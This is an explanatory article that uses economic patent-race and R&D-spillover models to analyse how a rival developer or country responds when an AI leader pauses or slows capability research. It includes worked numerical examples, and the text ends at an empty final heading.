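# Unilateral pauses in AI development races: what economic models say a rival does when one developer or country slows down

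## What a unilateral pause is and how economists describe a rival's response

A unilateral pause in artificial intelligence (AI) is a halt or partial cut (a "slowdown") in capability research by one developer or country, without an agreement that binds its rivals. Capability research is work that makes models more capable, mainly training stronger ones. A developer that pauses it can still sell its existing models and study how to make them safe. The developer or country with the more capable systems is the leader, and the one behind it is the follower. The frontier is the capability of the most advanced developer in the race. Most of the public debate concerns a pause by the United States or its companies, with China as the follower. The research group Epoch AI has measured China's lag at about seven months on average.

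Since the late 1970s, economists have modelled patent races, in which firms spend on research to reach an invention first and each firm's spending changes the value of research to the others. A unilateral pause is one move in this kind of race, and its effect depends heavily on how the other side responds.

### Does a pause hand the race to the rival?

Many American politicians think a pause would help the country's rivals. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that the country would lose its edge over China if it imposed a moratorium on AI development, according to a Reuters report cited in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

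Prasad and Welch give an argument for these assertions in *AI Race*, where they distinguish definite races from indefinite ones. A marathon is definite because it has a finish line, and a runner who rests halfway loses nothing if he still comes in first. An indefinite race has no finish line, so being behind is dangerous whenever it happens. Their example is the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War, in which neither side could gain an irreversible edge and Germany feared attack if its fleet fell short. They think the AI race is also indefinite. If China drew level for a while, and its leaders did not expect the parity to last, they might decide that they had to move on Taiwan then or lose the chance. The rival in this scenario only has to keep working at the same pace.

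Another argument on the same side concerns safety. A leader can use its lead as time for caution, and that time is probably most valuable late in the race, when the systems are most dangerous. A country that uses it early may reach that stage level with a rival and with no time left to pause. The economist Li Gan derives a result of this kind in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026): a slowdown that keeps the leader in front can still shorten how long it could halt later.

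The opposing camp disputes the assumption that a rival's progress is independent of the leader's. The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that AI knowledge leaks so readily that racing ahead often speeds up competitors. Their best example is o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, released in September 2024. OpenAI disclosed little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach could work at scale. Competitors shifted their efforts to it, and four months later the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. If a leader's advances speed up its rivals, a leader that pauses should give them less to learn from.

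The same camp also argues that each country's investment looks like a threat to the other and provokes more investment, a pattern that scholars of international relations call the security dilemma. A country that eases off might therefore take some pressure off its rival. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, then at OpenAI, described the commercial counterpart in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They wrote that in a race without an end point, companies have reason to hurry to stay ahead, especially when the gap between them is small.

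The o1 case is good evidence that a release helps followers, but weaker evidence about a pause, because it doesn't show how fast DeepSeek would have moved with nothing new to follow. Knowledge also leaks at different rates. Arbel and Tokson themselves name stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, where leads have lasted for decades because they rest on factories and on skills that nobody can copy from a document. People who agree that knowledge leaks can still disagree about what to do. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, attributes China's closeness partly to distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and wants to stop the copying to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

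### Effort, position and danger

Part of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether the rival changes its effort (the money, chips and people it puts into research), whether its position relative to the leader improves, and whether the danger both sides share goes down. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the other two.

An invented example shows how the first two differ. Suppose the leader has a capability of 100 points and the follower has 70. The follower's own research adds 1 point a month. The follower also gains from diffusion, which is the progress it gets from the leader's work through publications, copied methods, hired staff, theft or distillation. Diffusion adds a tenth of the remaining gap each month, or 3 points at the start, so the follower advances 4 points a month. The leader also advances 4 points a month, so the gap stays at 30 until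 the leader halts.

| Months since the halt | Follower's capability | Gap | Follower's progress in the next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0 | 30.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 80.8 | 19.2 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 88.7 | 11.3 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 98.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

The follower slows down every month but still gains on the leader, and it catches up in the fourteenth month. This arithmetic simplifies the rule in Gan's model of two countries, where diffusion also weakens as the gap narrows. The claims that the rival would slow down too and that it would catch up are therefore compatible, since both are true in this example.

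The follower's progress also slowed without any drop in its effort. Its own research stayed at 1 point a month throughout, and only the copying stopped. If the follower instead relaxes when the leader halts and cuts its own research by half, it still catches up in the nineteenth month.

The same numbers give two measures of the lead. The raw lead is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, which is seven and a half months for a 30-point gap at 4 points a month. The catch-up time is how long the leader could halt before the follower drew level, which is nearly fourteen months. When the follower's progress depends partly on diffusion, the catch-up time is longer than the raw lead, so a leader seven months ahead could pause for more than seven months before losing its lead, though not indefinitely.

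Danger is measured as a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. The event can be a breakthrough or, as here, a disaster. The chance over a longer period depends on the sum of the monthly hazards. In an example Gan uses, twelve monthly hazards of 1 percent add up to 0.12, so the chance of disaster within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent.

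If two developers each add 1 percent a month to the risk of a disaster that would strike both, and their race lasts 12 months, the monthly risks sum to 0.24 and the chance of disaster is about 21 percent. If one pauses and the other carries on unchanged, the monthly risk halves. But if the race then takes 30 months, the sum rises to 0.30 and the chance of disaster to about 26 percent. Safety research done in the extra months would lower the risk, perhaps by a lot, since what people learn early protects every later system. Whether the pause helps depends on whether that reduction outweighs the risk added by the longer race, and on who is ahead when the systems become most dangerous. In Gan's scenario, which uses assumed numbers rather than estimates, some domestic rules that lower the leader's own risk of causing a catastrophe raise the risk for the world, because they slow the leader late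 in the race, when the follower can catch up at high capability.

### Strategic complements and strategic substitutes

A developer's best response is the research effort that serves it best, given what its rival does. When the leader cuts its effort, economists call the two developers' efforts strategic complements if the follower's best response is to cut too, and strategic substitutes if its best response is to increase its effort. Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer coined both terms in a 1985 article about firms choosing how much to produce.

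The distinction comes down to a sign. Write V(x, y) for the follower's payoff, where x is its own effort and y the leader's. The follower raises x until a little more effort no longer pays, which is where ∂V/∂x = 0. What matters is how a change in y shifts that point, and the cross-partial derivative ∂²V/∂x∂y measures this: it is the change in the return to the follower's effort when the leader does slightly more. The slope of the best response is

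dx/dy = −(∂²V/∂x∂y) / (∂²V/∂x²).

With diminishing returns, the denominator is negative at a best response, so the slope has the same sign as the cross-partial. The rivals' choices are strategic complements if that sign is positive and strategic substitutes if it is negative.

Suppose the follower's payoff is V = (12 + cy)x − x², where x is its own effort and y is the leader's. The cross-partial is c, and the follower's best response is x = (12 + cy)/2. If the leader cuts its effort from 4 to 2, the follower's effort falls from 8 to 7 when c = 1 and rises from 4 to 5 when c = −1. When c = 0, the follower carries on at 6 whatever the leader does.

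A rival could plausibly respond to a pause by reducing or increasing its effort. A developer running level with its rival may work hard mainly because the rival does, and ease off when the rival slows. A developer that had almost given up on catching a fast leader may decide that effort is worthwhile again once the leader slows. Copying could also push effort in either direction. If the follower builds on the leader's results, fewer results make its own research less productive, which suggests that the two developers' efforts are complements. But late movers can also free-ride on the front-runner's research, an advantage that Askell and colleagues list, and a follower that loses this advantage may have to do more of the research itself. If China relies on copying, that is a good reason to expect its progress to slow during a pause by the leader, but a much weaker reason to expect it to reduce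 its effort.

The direction of a rival's response can change even within one model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competing laboratories and finds that when one holds back a little, the others may slow down or speed up, depending on how large the commercial prize for winning is relative to the value each laboratory keeps anyway. So it cannot be true in general that AI research efforts are complements.

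A follower can benefit from a leader's pause without having any reason to change its own effort, so the fact that it would welcome a pause is not evidence about whether it would speed up. Suppose the follower's payoff above also included a term of −3y, so that the leader's effort hurt the follower directly. If the leader cut its effort from 4 to 2, the follower would gain 6 from this term, on top of any other effect of the cut. Its best response would not change, because the new term does not depend on x.

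### What the leader stops doing

The analysis above treats every pause as a lower y. Real proposals differ in what they stop, and so in what a rival would see and receive.

The simplest kind of unilateral pause is a halt in training. The open letter that Prasad and Welch criticise asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. A laboratory that complied alone would have paused unilaterally. If the leader halts, the frontier stays where it is until someone passes it. The follower then has a fixed target and a date by which it might catch up, which could tempt it to keep going. It can still learn from the models already on sale, though it learns less from them as it catches up. It also has to consider that the leader may come back quickly, since chips ordered before a halt keep arriving during it.

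A limit on inputs slows the leader without stopping it. In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, Parrack (2026) defines pacing as running frontier research below its maximum speed, for instance by capping the computing power ("compute") that laboratories spend on it, while they continue to deploy AI. Such a cap may slow development less than it appears to. In Gan's model of a laboratory, going from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months at full speed. Halving the share of compute that goes to research extends this to about 22 months. A follower that sees its rival lose four months has a weaker reason to change its plans than one that sees its rival stop. It may even face stiffer competition for customers if the leader uses the spare compute to serve them.

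In a release delay, a company holds a finished model back from the public while research continues internally. Askell and colleagues count willingness to do this as part of responsible development. It hardly belongs with the other kinds of pause, because capability keeps growing, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* separates it from pacing for that reason. In the newsletter's example, distillation and similar techniques are worth six months of progress to Chinese laboratories. If American companies then hold their models for six months longer, the Chinese laboratories lose about six months of newer models to learn from, and the balance between the two may barely change. The delay also keeps rivals from learning that an approach works, as they did from o1. They can still learn through channels that don't depend on a public product, such as theft, hiring staff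 and talk between researchers.

A release delay also makes it harder for a rival to tell how far ahead the leader is. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, so a longer delay would shrink the measured American lead even if the actual lead were growing. A follower that judged by releases might conclude that the leader had stalled and make a final push to win, while one that suspected a hidden lead might push because it believed it was further behind than the releases suggested.

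## One of two equal firms cuts its research

In a patent race between two identical firms, neither has a lead or hidden progress, so the main thing to explain is how the rival changes its effort. Both firms seek the same invention, and the first to find it takes a prize while the other gets nothing. A firm's research spending determines its hazard rate of success. A firm with a rate of 0.35 a year has roughly a 3 percent chance of succeeding in any given month, however long it has been trying.

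Two economics papers solved this race with different assumptions about how firms pay for research. In *Market Structure and Innovation*, Loury (1979) assumes that each firm commits a single sum at the start. Lee and Wilde (1980), in a reformulation of the same title, add a running cost that each firm pays until one wins. Loury found that each firm spends less on research as competitors are added, while Lee and Wilde found that each spends more. A full halt by one of two firms is the reverse case, because it reduces the number of competitors from two to one.

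### The two payoffs

Consider the firm that carries on, which is the rival of the one that pauses. Let x be its research spending and h(x) its success rate, with diminishing returns to spending. Let a be the success rate of the firm that pauses, r the discount rate and P the value of the prize on the day of success. The rival's expected payoff is

Loury: P·h/(a + h + r) − x

Lee and Wilde: (P·h − x)/(a + h + r) − F

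Without discounting, the rival would win with probability h/(a + h), its share of the combined success rate. The r in the denominator allows for the fact that a later prize is worth less. In Loury's race x sits outside the fraction because the firm pays it whatever happens. In Lee and Wilde's race x sits inside, since the payments stop when the race ends, and F is a set-up cost that the firm pays once. (Loury treats the prize as a perpetual flow of income, so P here stands for the value of that flow.)

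### When research is a running cost

Write W for the value of being in Lee and Wilde's race, leaving out the set-up cost: W = (P·h − x)/(a + h + r). The rival raises x until W stops growing. Setting the derivative of the fraction to zero gives (P·h′ − 1)(a + h + r) = h′(P·h − x), and dividing both sides by a + h + r turns this into

h′(x)·(P − W) = 1.

A firm's last dollar of research spending raises its success rate by h′. Success replaces a race worth W to the firm with a prize worth P, so the firm gains P − W. If one firm cuts its research, its rival is less likely to lose, which raises the rival's W. The prize stays the same, so P − W shrinks, the rival's last dollar no longer pays for itself, and the rival spends less.

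The slope of its best response confirms this:

dx/da = −(P·h′ − 1) / {[(a + r)P + x]·h″}.

Diminishing returns make h″ negative. The first-order condition can also be written (a + r)(P·h′ − 1) = h − x·h′, and the right-hand side is positive whenever racing is profitable, so P·h′ is greater than 1. The slope is therefore positive, so the two firms' efforts are strategic complements. The argument holds for a cut of any size, so a small cut and a full halt both reduce the rival's effort.

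### When firms commit the money at the start

The first-order condition in Loury's race is

P·h′(x)·(a + r)/(a + h + r)² = 1.

The pausing firm's rate, a, enters only through the fraction, whose derivative with respect to a is (h − a − r)/(a + h + r)³. The rival therefore responds to a cut by spending less if its own success rate, h, is greater than a + r, and more if h is smaller.

When one firm cuts its research, its rival's research spending becomes more likely to earn the prize, which encourages the rival to spend more. But the rival also has less need to spend, because it is more likely to win with the effort it already makes. This second effect is stronger only when the rival is already much faster than the firm that cut back.

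Equal firms have the same success rate, so h = a, and h is less than a + r whenever the discount rate r is positive. A small cut by one firm therefore always leads the other to spend more. As the cut deepens, a falls, and h may eventually exceed a + r. Further cuts then lead the rival to spend less.

A full halt reduces the rival's effort if the discount rate r is below about 0.62 times h, the success rate each firm had while both were racing, and increases it if r is above that level. The fraction (a + r)/(a + h + r)² takes the same value at two different levels of a + r whose product is h². The halt lowers a + r from h + r to r, so it leaves the rival's effort unchanged when r(h + r) = h², which gives the 0.62 threshold. This result holds for any success-rate function with diminishing returns.

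### A worked example

Suppose the success rate is the square root of spending and the prize is 1. In Lee and Wilde's race, the rival's best response is h = √[(a + r)² + (a + r)] − (a + r). In Loury's race, it is the h that solves 2h(a + r + h)² = a + r. The table gives the rival's success rate per year.

| Race | Both firms racing | The other firm halves its success rate | The other firm halts |
|---|---|---|---|
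| Lee and Wilde, discount rate 0.05 | 0.348 | 0.300 | 0.179 |
| Loury, discount rate 0.05 | 0.353 | 0.346 | 0.260 |
| Loury, discount rate 0.5 | 0.317 | 0.334 | 0.348 |

With running costs, a full halt by one firm almost halves the rival's success rate and cuts the rival's spending by nearly three-quarters. The expected wait for the breakthrough rises from 1.4 years to 5.6. The wait would have been 2.9 years if the rival had kept its old pace, so the rival's slowdown roughly doubles it.

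The pause also benefits the rival, raising the value of the race to it from 0.30 to 0.64 and making it certain to win eventually. If the other firm only halves its success rate, the rival's chance of winning rises from 50 to 63 percent, even though the rival slows down too.

In Loury's race at the same discount rate, a small cut and a full halt have opposite effects on the rival. When one firm lowers its success rate from 0.353 to 0.304, the other raises its own from 0.3528 to 0.3536, the largest increase any cut produces. The rival works slightly harder than at the start after any cut of up to about 27 percent, and less hard after a deeper one. The increase is too small to matter in practice, but the drop to 0.26 after a full halt is large. So at this discount rate, both cost assumptions lead to similar results for a serious pause.

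The answers differ when r is 0.5, meaning the prize loses about 40 percent of its value with each year of waiting. A full halt then raises the rival's rate from 0.317 to 0.348. That increase replaces only a tenth of the research the other firm withdrew, so the breakthrough still comes later.

Few companies are that impatient, but the rival's response depends on the ratio of the discount rate to the success rate. If each firm has only a 3 percent chance of success per year, an ordinary discount rate of 5 percent is enough for one firm's halt to make the other work harder. Firms that think they are close to success are more likely to ease off when a competitor stops.

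### A halt with an end date

The halt so far has lasted for the rest of the race, but most proposed pauses are temporary. Suppose that in Lee and Wilde's race one firm stops for six months and both firms know when it will return. The rival's value W then changes over time, because it depends partly on what happens when competition resumes. With the same numbers, the rival lowers its success rate from 0.348 to 0.324 when the halt starts, then gradually raises it back to 0.348 by the end. Its spending initially falls by 13 percent, compared with nearly three-quarters after a permanent halt.

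The rival has about a 15 percent chance of winning during those six months. If it doesn't, the two firms start level again, so the pause lowers the pausing firm's chance of winning from 50 to about 42 percent. A rival that expected a short pause would therefore have little reason to slow down, even under the cost assumption that most favours slowing down.

### Which cost assumption fits AI

AI developers have both committed and running costs. A data centre takes years to plan and build, and a developer that has signed the contracts owes the money whether or not a competitor pauses, which looks like Loury's committed sum. But the developer can still decide from month to month how much computing power to use for research. Gan models AI laboratories similarly. A laboratory's installed chips double every six months whatever it does, and it chooses how to divide them between capability research,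 safety research and customers. A chip that runs experiments can't serve customers at the same time, so research has a running cost even when the chip is already paid for.

Lee and Wilde's version can include both kinds of spending, with the data centre as the set-up cost F. F affects whether a firm enters the race, but it drops out of the first-order condition, so it doesn't affect how hard the firm works after entering. Their version seems the better guide to a pause of a few months, when nobody can build much.

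Commitments made in advance could still weaken the response. Suppose the rival already devotes every chip it can get to research, and the last chip is worth clearly more in research than in any other use. A modest cut by its competitor then doesn't change what the rival does, because full use is still its best choice. The rival would slow down only if the cut were deep enough to make the last chip more valuable elsewhere, and it couldn't speed up much because it has no spare chips.

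Loury's version is more useful for a long pause, where the rival is deciding whether to order its next data centre. His formula describes money that the rival commits after it learns of the pause, and earlier commitments are fixed. A pause announced years ahead could therefore change the rival's building plans, while a surprise pause would at first affect only how the rival uses the chips it has.

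### When the loser can copy the winner

Both versions assume that the loser gets nothing, which is hard to defend for AI. DeepSeek only followed o1 with its R1, but coming second was presumably still worth something to it. Doraszelski (2008), in *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, gives the loser a payoff of its own, which I'll write as L in the notation above. The value of a race with running costs then satisfies

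r·W = h·(P − W) + a·(L − W) − x.

The left side is the return the firm requires on an asset worth W. The right side is the gain from winning plus the change in value if the other firm wins, each multiplied by its rate, minus the running cost. A small increase in the other firm's rate changes W by (L − W)/(r + a + h) per unit. If L is smaller than W, the firm is worse off when the other wins, and it does less research when the other pauses, as before. If L is larger than W, the firm benefits from the other's success because it can copy it. A pause removes that prospect, so the firm has to do more of the work itself. Doraszelski calls the first case a preemption game and the second a waiting game.

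In the worked example with a discount rate of 0.05, the dividing line is a loser's payoff of 0.64, the value of the race to a firm that runs alone. In the extreme case, the loser can copy the invention immediately and for free, so L = 1. Two racing firms then each have a success rate of only 0.114, because each hopes the other will do the work. If one halts, the other raises its rate to 0.179. The firm that halts ends up slightly better off, with a payoff of 0.78 instead of 0.77, because it collects the same prize without paying for research.

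After one firm halts completely, the rival's effort settles at 0.179 whatever the loser's payoff is, because a firm running alone can neither lose nor copy. Copying affects only how much effort the rival was making before the halt. A rival that was racing hard for fear of coming second therefore cuts its effort a lot, while one that was waiting to imitate raises its effort somewhat.

### When research leaks along the way

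Knowledge can also leak while the research is still going on, and this kind of leak tends to push the sign the other way. The standard model comes from d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*. It has no race and no single winner. Two firms do research to lower their production costs and then sell the same product, each choosing how much to make. A fraction β of each firm's research also lowers the other's costs, so firm i has a unit cost of A − x_i − β·x_j, where x_i is its own research and x_j the other firm's. Its profit works out as

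(1/9b)·[m + (2 − β)·x_i + (2β − 1)·x_j]² − γ·x_i²/2,

where m is the gap between the highest price that any customer would pay and the starting unit cost, b measures how quickly the price falls as output rises, and γ measures how expensive research is.

A firm's response to its competitor's research has the same sign as (2β − 1). In this market, a firm's sales depend twice as strongly on its own costs as on its competitor's. One unit of research by the competitor lowers the firm's own costs by β, which helps its sales by 2β, and lowers the competitor's costs by 1, which hurts the firm's sales by 1. When β is above one half, the first effect is larger, so the firm sells more when its competitor does more research. A firm that sells more also gains more from each further reduction in cost. Research efforts are therefore strategic complements when β is above one half and strategic substitutes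 when it is below.

Hanna's *R&D Rivalry and Cooperation in Duopoly* gives the best-response formula for this model, which can be used to calculate the effect of a full halt. With b and γ both equal to 1 and β at 0.2, each firm does 0.77m of research while both are active. If one stops, the other almost doubles its research, to 1.43m. With β at 0.8, each firm starts at 0.51m, and if one stops, the other cuts its research to 0.39m. Greater leakage therefore reduces research while both firms are active, and it also leads the rival to respond to a halt by doing less research instead of more.

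β depends on what kind of research the firm stops. In an erratum to their article, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) suggest that general, early-stage research leaks more than work on a specific product, and that knowledge spreads more easily when firms sell standardised goods. If this holds for AI, halting basic work on training methods would be more likely to slow a rival than halting engineering work on one company's products.

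The two accounts are compatible because they cover different kinds of copying. In Doraszelski's model, the loser imitates a finished invention after the race, which gives it a reason to wait. In the spillover model, a rival's research is useful to a firm only in combination with the firm's own sales and costs, and more of it makes the firm's own research more profitable. AI developers probably copy in both ways, since distillation requires a finished AI model, while papers and new staff spread ideas earlier. Whether one developer's cut raises or lowers its rival's research then depends on which kind of copying matters more, and neither economic model measures that.

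### What the simple race leaves out

The patent race model is easy to solve because it assumes that a firm's chance of success at any moment depends only on its current spending. A firm that has worked for ten years is therefore no closer to the invention than one that started today, and Doraszelski (2003) points out that knowledge then has no strategic value. This is why the two firms were level again after the six-month halt above if neither had won by then. An AI developer returning from a pause, by contrast, would face a rival that had kept six months of improvements to its models and methods.

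The two firms are equal only if neither has a lead. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, where firms build up experience, even a tiny head start can keep a competitor out if both would lose money by racing to the end.

The combined success rate is also the sum of the two firms' rates, so neither firm's work makes the other's more productive. Müller and Upmann (2026) drop this assumption in *Returns to Scale and Strategic Regimes in Innovation Races*. They find that firms try to invest first when joint research has decreasing returns, and invest at the same time when their efforts reinforce each other strongly enough.

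Finally, the most a firm can lose in this race is its money. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds a risk of disaster that would end both firms' profits, which gives a rival a reason to stop that is unrelated to the prize.

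## A firm with a head start pauses, or the firm behind does

In the patent race of the previous section, past research gave a firm no advantage, but real firms keep what they have learned. From the early 1980s, economists studied races in which progress accumulates and each firm can see how far the other has got. In these races, a lead affects how hard both firms work, and a pause matters mainly because it changes the lead.

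### Why a firm that is behind may give up

Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole begin *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* with a race in which a firm's chance of success per month rises with its experience, while its monthly cost stays the same. One firm alone would make money, but two firms that both stayed until the end would lose money, so even a tiny head start keeps the second firm out.

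A beginner's chance of success each month is too small to justify that month's cost, so early research pays off only later. Once a firm has enough experience, continuing is worthwhile even against an active rival. The leader reaches that point first and will not quit afterwards, and the follower, which is still short of it, would lose money by continuing. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower quits at the start, even if its chance of making the discovery first was almost as good as the leader's.

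This model has no pauses, because it treats a firm that stops as gone for good, but its logic extends to them. If a leader with a six-month head start halts for four months, and the follower knows it will return, the leader comes back two months ahead, which is still enough to keep the follower out. The follower also can't profit during those four months, as long as its monthly chance of success remains too small to cover its costs. If the leader halts for eight months, the follower can become the more experienced firm, and then the former leader has to quit. A leader in this race can therefore halt for up to the length of its raw lead without being overtaken.

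Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner often behaves as if it had no rival. Otherwise, competition affects the winner only in the first stage. The outcome also depends on how much each side values the prize and how efficiently it makes progress, so a follower that values the prize far more than the leader does is presumably harder to discourage.

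### A race with three steps to go

The last model in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* lets firms choose their pace and is simple enough to solve by hand. In each period a firm can stand still at no cost, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one. The first to reach the finish wins. If both reach it in the same period, the firm that has gone further wins, and a coin toss settles a tie. Each firm knows where its rival stood at the end of the last period, but not what the rival is doing now.

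Let the prize be 100, a single step cost 4 and a sprint cost 12, and suppose the leader has three steps to go.

If the firms are level, both sprint and finish together after two periods. Each spends 24 for an even chance of winning 100, so its position is worth 50 − 24 = 26.

A follower one step behind can draw level only if it sprints while the leader takes a single step. If the leader never sprinted, the follower always would, but then the leader would sprint too and the follower would waste its money. So each firm chooses its move at random. The leader takes the single step with a probability p that leaves the follower indifferent between sprinting and quitting. Being level with two steps to go is worth 50 − 12 = 38, so 38p = 12 and p is about 0.32. The follower sprints only about 9 percent of the time. Its position is worth nothing, because quitting pays nothing and sprinting is worth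 the same to it on average.

A follower two steps behind would still be at least one step behind after a sprint, and that position is worth nothing, so the follower quits. The leader then walks to the finish and earns 12.

| Leader's advantage | Leader's average steps per period | Follower's average steps per period | Value to leader | Value to follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.0 | 26 | 26 |
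| 1 step | 1.7 | 0.2 | 83 | 0 |
| 2 steps or more | 1.0 | 0 | 88 | 0 |

Effort peaks when the firms are level because the next move then matters most. If a firm slips one step behind, the value of its position falls from 26 to zero, whereas a follower three steps behind gains nothing from a single sprint. Other models produce the same pattern. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) added luck to the race and found that the leader works harder than the follower and that efforts rise as the gap closes. In *Dynamic R&D Competition*, Grossman and Shapiro (1987) found much the same in a two-stage race, where both firms step up their research if the follower catches up.

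### What a pause costs at each distance

Now let the leader announce, with three steps to go, that it will stand still for one period.

| Leader's advantage | Follower's best move during the pause | Leader's value before | Leader's value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Moves ahead | 26 | 0 |
| 1 step | Sprints and leads by one step | 83 | 0 |
| 2 steps | Sprints and draws level | 88 | 26 |
| 3 steps | Stays out | 88 | 88 |

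A leader that pauses when it is three steps ahead loses only time, because the follower would have to spend 12 to close two of those steps and would reach a position worth nothing. If the lead is only two steps, spending 12 brings the follower level, a position worth 26, so a follower that had given up starts racing again. Both firms then take two steps per period until the finish, whereas before the pause only the leader was moving, at one step per period.

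In general, a pause in this race is safe if it is shorter than half the raw lead, because a follower that sprints moves at twice the leader's usual pace. The catch-up time was nearly twice the raw lead in the opening section's example, because that follower relied on copying and could not speed up. A developer can sprint if it has idle chips or an untapped budget, but not if it already uses every chip it can get.

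The follower's response also depends on the stage of the race. If the leader has seven steps to go instead of three, drawing level is worth only 2 to the follower, because both firms would have to sprint for four periods. A follower two steps behind then ignores a one-period pause. The leader can therefore pause early with a two-step lead without provoking a response, but not late in the race, when caution is probably worth most.

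Part of the harm to the leader comes from announcing the pause. If the leader skipped a period without warning, a follower two steps behind would expect it to move, stay out of the race, and learn of the pause too late to use it. When the leader announces a pause of fixed length, the follower knows in advance how long it has to catch up. The leader could instead pause on the condition that it restarts as soon as the follower moves, though how well that works depends on how quickly it notices. If firms learn of each other's moves in half the time, the gap at which a follower will still compete also halves. A follower two steps behind could then gain only one step before the leader responded, and the remaining gap would be too large to be worth contesting, so the leader could stay paused for as long as it kept monitoring the follower.

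### How a follower gets past

A follower can also overtake through luck if research has separate stages. In the same paper's two-stage race, a firm needs a preliminary breakthrough before it can work on the final invention. A firm with less experience may make that breakthrough first and take the lead.

Suppose the final prize is worth 100 and the discount rate is 5 percent. Research costs 10 a year in both stages. The success rate is 0.2 a year in the first stage and 0.5 in the second. A firm alone in the second stage has a position worth

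(0.5 × 100 − 10)/(0.05 + 0.5) = 73.

If both firms reach that stage, each position is worth

(0.5 × 100 − 10)/(0.05 + 2 × 0.5) = 38.

While both firms are in the first stage, a breakthrough is worth 73 to each, because the other firm will then quit. Multiplying by the success rate gives an expected gain of 14.5 a year, which is more than the cost of 10, so both stay in. After one firm breaks through, a breakthrough is worth only 38 to the other. Its expected gain is then 7.6 a year, less than the cost, so it quits.

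If the leader then halts for good, reaching the second stage is worth 73 to the follower again, and it resumes work. If the halt is temporary and has T years remaining, reaching that stage is worth 73 − 35e^(−0.55T) to the follower, and this has to exceed 50 for the research to be worthwhile. The follower therefore works only while more than about nine months remain. It would not resume work during a six-month halt. During a two-year halt, it would work for the first fifteen months, with a 22 percent chance of reaching the second stage, and stop again if it had not succeeded.

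OpenAI's o1 looks like a preliminary breakthrough of this kind, but DeepSeek followed it instead of giving up. The two-stage race assumes that one firm's breakthrough doesn't help the other, and o1 helped DeepSeek. Evidence that the current followers in AI have given up is hard to find. Chinese developers are still racing, so it wouldn't take a pause by the leading American firms to bring them back in. The models of discouragement may fit smaller companies better, especially those that have stopped training frontier models and might start again if the frontier stopped advancing.

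### When the firm behind works harder

In Doraszelski's 2003 model, the follower works harder than the leader, which reverses the usual ranking. A firm's success rate depends on what it already knows as well as on what it spends now, so a leader can ease off and rely on what it has already learned. The follower has to make up for knowing less by working harder.

In the previous section's running-cost race, a firm worked less hard the more its place in the race was already worth. Knowledge makes the leader's place worth more, so the leader has less to gain from success and spends less. If the leader's knowledge adds 0.5 a year to its success rate and the follower has no such knowledge, then with the earlier numbers the leader's current work adds another 0.21. The follower's work gives it a rate of 0.40, compared with 0.35 in a race between equals. The follower spends about three and a half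 times as much as the leader, but the leader still wins 64 percent of the time.

If this leader stops completely and permanently, so that its knowledge produces nothing either, the follower's success rate falls from 0.40 to 0.18. The follower slows down because it had been working hard only to keep up, and it goes on to win.

This calculation holds knowledge fixed, so it leaves out the incentive to do research in order to build up knowledge. If each addition to knowledge is worth more than the last, the leader may have the stronger reason to invest, which would restore the usual ranking. This could plausibly be true of AI, since a developer with better models can use them to speed up its own research.

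### A follower that deploys too early

A follower can also respond to being behind by taking risks. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states racing to use a dangerous technology such as an AI weapon. Each state's knowledge rises through three levels at random intervals. At the third level, the technology is safe. Before that, a state can wait, deploy at the limit of what it knows or, at the second level, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster reduces both states' payoffs by 1. Losing the race reduces the loser's payoff by e, a number between 0 and 1 that they call the enmity between the two states.

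When two rivals are level and both waiting, each has an even chance of losing. If one deploys the weaker version, the attempt ends the race with some probability s and causes a disaster with a smaller probability d. Deploying reduces its expected losses from the race by about s·e/2 but adds an expected loss of d from disaster, so it does better by deploying when e·s is greater than 2d. A follower makes a similar comparison with a larger d, because it barely understands the only version it can deploy.

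With the values from one of their examples, a follower's attempt has an 11 percent chance of disaster, while a leader that holds back a level faces only 1 percent. Suppose either attempt has a 14 percent chance of ending the race, whether in a win or a disaster. The follower then has a 3 percent chance of winning each time it tries. If enmity is 0.9, it tries anyway, because losing is nearly as bad as disaster. The model then gives a 41 percent chance that the race ends in disaster when one side is behind, compared with 7 percent when neither is ahead. If enmity is 0.5, the follower waits, and the chance is about 7 percent in both cases.

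So a leader that pauses and lets a hostile, capable follower catch up may make the world safer but lose its lead. A pause by a leader that is very far ahead could make the world more dangerous, because a follower whose technology has almost no chance of working won't deploy it, but may start to gamble as it catches up. Stafford and colleagues warn against reading their results as advice to widen or narrow gaps, and think reducing enmity may work better. Their model fixes the pace of research, so it can't show whether a follower would work harder during a pause.

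In the model, a pause spent on safety research can make disaster more likely if the research reduces the risk only slightly. In an example with low enmity, a leader and a follower both hold back when deploying at the limit of their knowledge carries a 21 percent risk of disaster. If research cuts that risk to 16 percent, both deploy at the limit straight away, and the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4 percent to about 17 percent. Further safety improvements then reduce that chance.

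### The follower pauses first

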